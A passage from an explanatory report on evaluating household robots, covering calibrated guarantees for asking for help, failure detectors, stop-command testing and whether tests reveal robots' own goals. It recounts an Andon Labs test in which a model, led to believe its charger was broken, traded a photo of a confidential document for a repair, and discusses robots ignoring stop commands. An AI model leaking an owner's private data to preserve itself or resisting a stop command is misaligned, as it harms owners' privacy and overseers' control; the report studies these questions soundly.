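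The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, the score of its correct action is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The correct action drops off the list only if its score takes one of the two lowest places, which happens 10% of the time. This holds however badly the model's scores match reality, though a robot with a poor model has to ask for help more often. A stronger guarantee requires more past cases. To guarantee 99.9%, a designer needs at least 999, the same order of magnitude as the 3,000 clean trials above.

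If a robot had to make ten decisions in a task, each with its own 90% guarantee and independent errors, it would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, using the lowest score that any correct step received, so that the guarantee covers the entire sequence. In their experiments, robots using KnowNo needed less help than those using simpler methods to succeed about as often.

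The guarantee rests on several assumptions. New cases must resemble past ones, and they won't if a robot calibrated in tidy kitchens moves to a cluttered one. The person must answer correctly and be available, and the operator was unavailable when heat shut down their equipment during one of Tau's visits. The robot must also be able to carry out the action it chooses. KnowNo can establish that the owner wants the plastic bowl, but it doesn't prevent the robot from dropping it.

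The guarantee also covers only the average over all cases. A robot that was right 99% of the time about dishes and 60% of the time about medicines could still meet a 90% target if most of its work involved dishes. A designer can calibrate the two separately, but this requires enough past cases about medicines, and collecting those by trial and error could harm someone. With only 19 cases, an unlucky selection can leave the true rate well below 90%, so a real system would use hundreds.

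Later researchers have worked on some of these weaknesses. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2025), the threshold changes while the robot learns from a person, which helps when the person starts to do the task differently. The robot gets feedback only occasionally and asks for more help as its predictions get worse.

Others look for signs of failure in the robot's movement. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, calibrate an alarm using only successful runs, so nobody has to cause failures to collect examples. The alarm sounds when a run starts to look unlike the successful ones. Its guarantee covers false alarms but not the share of failures it catches, which would matter more to an owner. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, train a detector on the internal signals of a robot's AI model and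 test it on tasks that the detector has not seen. BlenDAgger responds to uncertainty by giving the person more control, which suits someone already operating the robot but not an owner who is at work.

### Finishing, asking and stopping

A robot that works alone needs to complete its task, recognise when it cannot, and let people stop it at any point. It can have any of these abilities without the others, so each needs its own test.

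Suppose two robots each attempt a chore 100 times. Robot A never asks for help, and it completes the chore 60 times and gets it wrong 40 times. Robot B completes it 50 times without help, asks for help 45 times and gets it wrong 5 times without asking. If only chores completed without help count, A wins by 60 to 50, but most people would still trust B more in their kitchen. A tester should therefore report how often a robot was wrong without asking. The tester should also report how often it asked unnecessarily, because a robot that always asks would get a perfect score on the first measure.

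A robot can recognise a danger and still handle it badly. In Andon Labs' tests, one model tried to warn people about some stairs by driving closer to photograph them, and drove over the edge. Earlier, models had steered the robot towards stairs because their instructions did not say that it had wheels. Sharrock and colleagues fixed that by adding a sentence, but they doubt that anyone could list every such limit for a more complicated machine.

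A robot's skill at a task is separate from its ability to stop on command. A robot may make every bed perfectly and still ignore a shout to stop. Figure's rule on interventions shows that staff were ready to step in, but a completion rate does not measure how quickly the robot stopped when they did.

A proper test would tell the robot to stop at moments it cannot predict, such as when it is carrying a full glass or leaning over a bed. Testers would measure how far it moved after the command, whether it ended up in a safe position, and whether it stayed still until somebody allowed it to continue. They should repeat the test with the network disconnected, and with people who have never seen the robot before, since half of those who tried to switch off Nao in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment needed more than one attempt. By the 3/n rule, 300 successful stops in a row would show only that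 the robot fails to stop less than 1% of the time.

### Why none of these tests shows goal-setting autonomy

In every test described here, people set the goal. Figure decided that the toys belonged in the basket and wrote down what a made bed looks like before the robot entered the room, and Andon Labs asked its robot for butter. KnowNo chooses between ways of carrying out an instruction, and asks for help when more than one fits. ALFUS defines autonomy as a robot's ability to achieve goals that its human operators assign. A robot with no goal of its own, like the game-playing robot in Kim and colleagues' taxonomy, could get a perfect score on every test.

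The tests could not detect such a goal either. If Figure 03 left the toys and rearranged the sofa cushions, the scorers would record a failure, just as they would if its camera had misread the room. To tell a goal from an error, a tester would have to see the robot return to the cushions in different rooms and find new ways to reach them when somebody moved them. The tester would then have to rule out that the habit came from people through the training data, which is hard with a model that has learned from tens of thousands of them.

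In one experiment, Andon Labs let the robot's battery run low and made the language model believe that its charger was broken. A person then offered to fix the charger in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture. Sharrock and colleagues think it may not have understood that the document was confidential. It was also complying with a person's request, as it had in the butter tasks. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the robot put its own survival above its owner's privacy.

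A robot can act alone without choosing its goal. Fox reports that Figure disposed of most of its older Figure 02 robots by having them jump into a furnace of molten steel, and the company says the footage is genuine. Figure trained an AI model for the jump on the movements of stunt performers, and the robots jumped autonomously.
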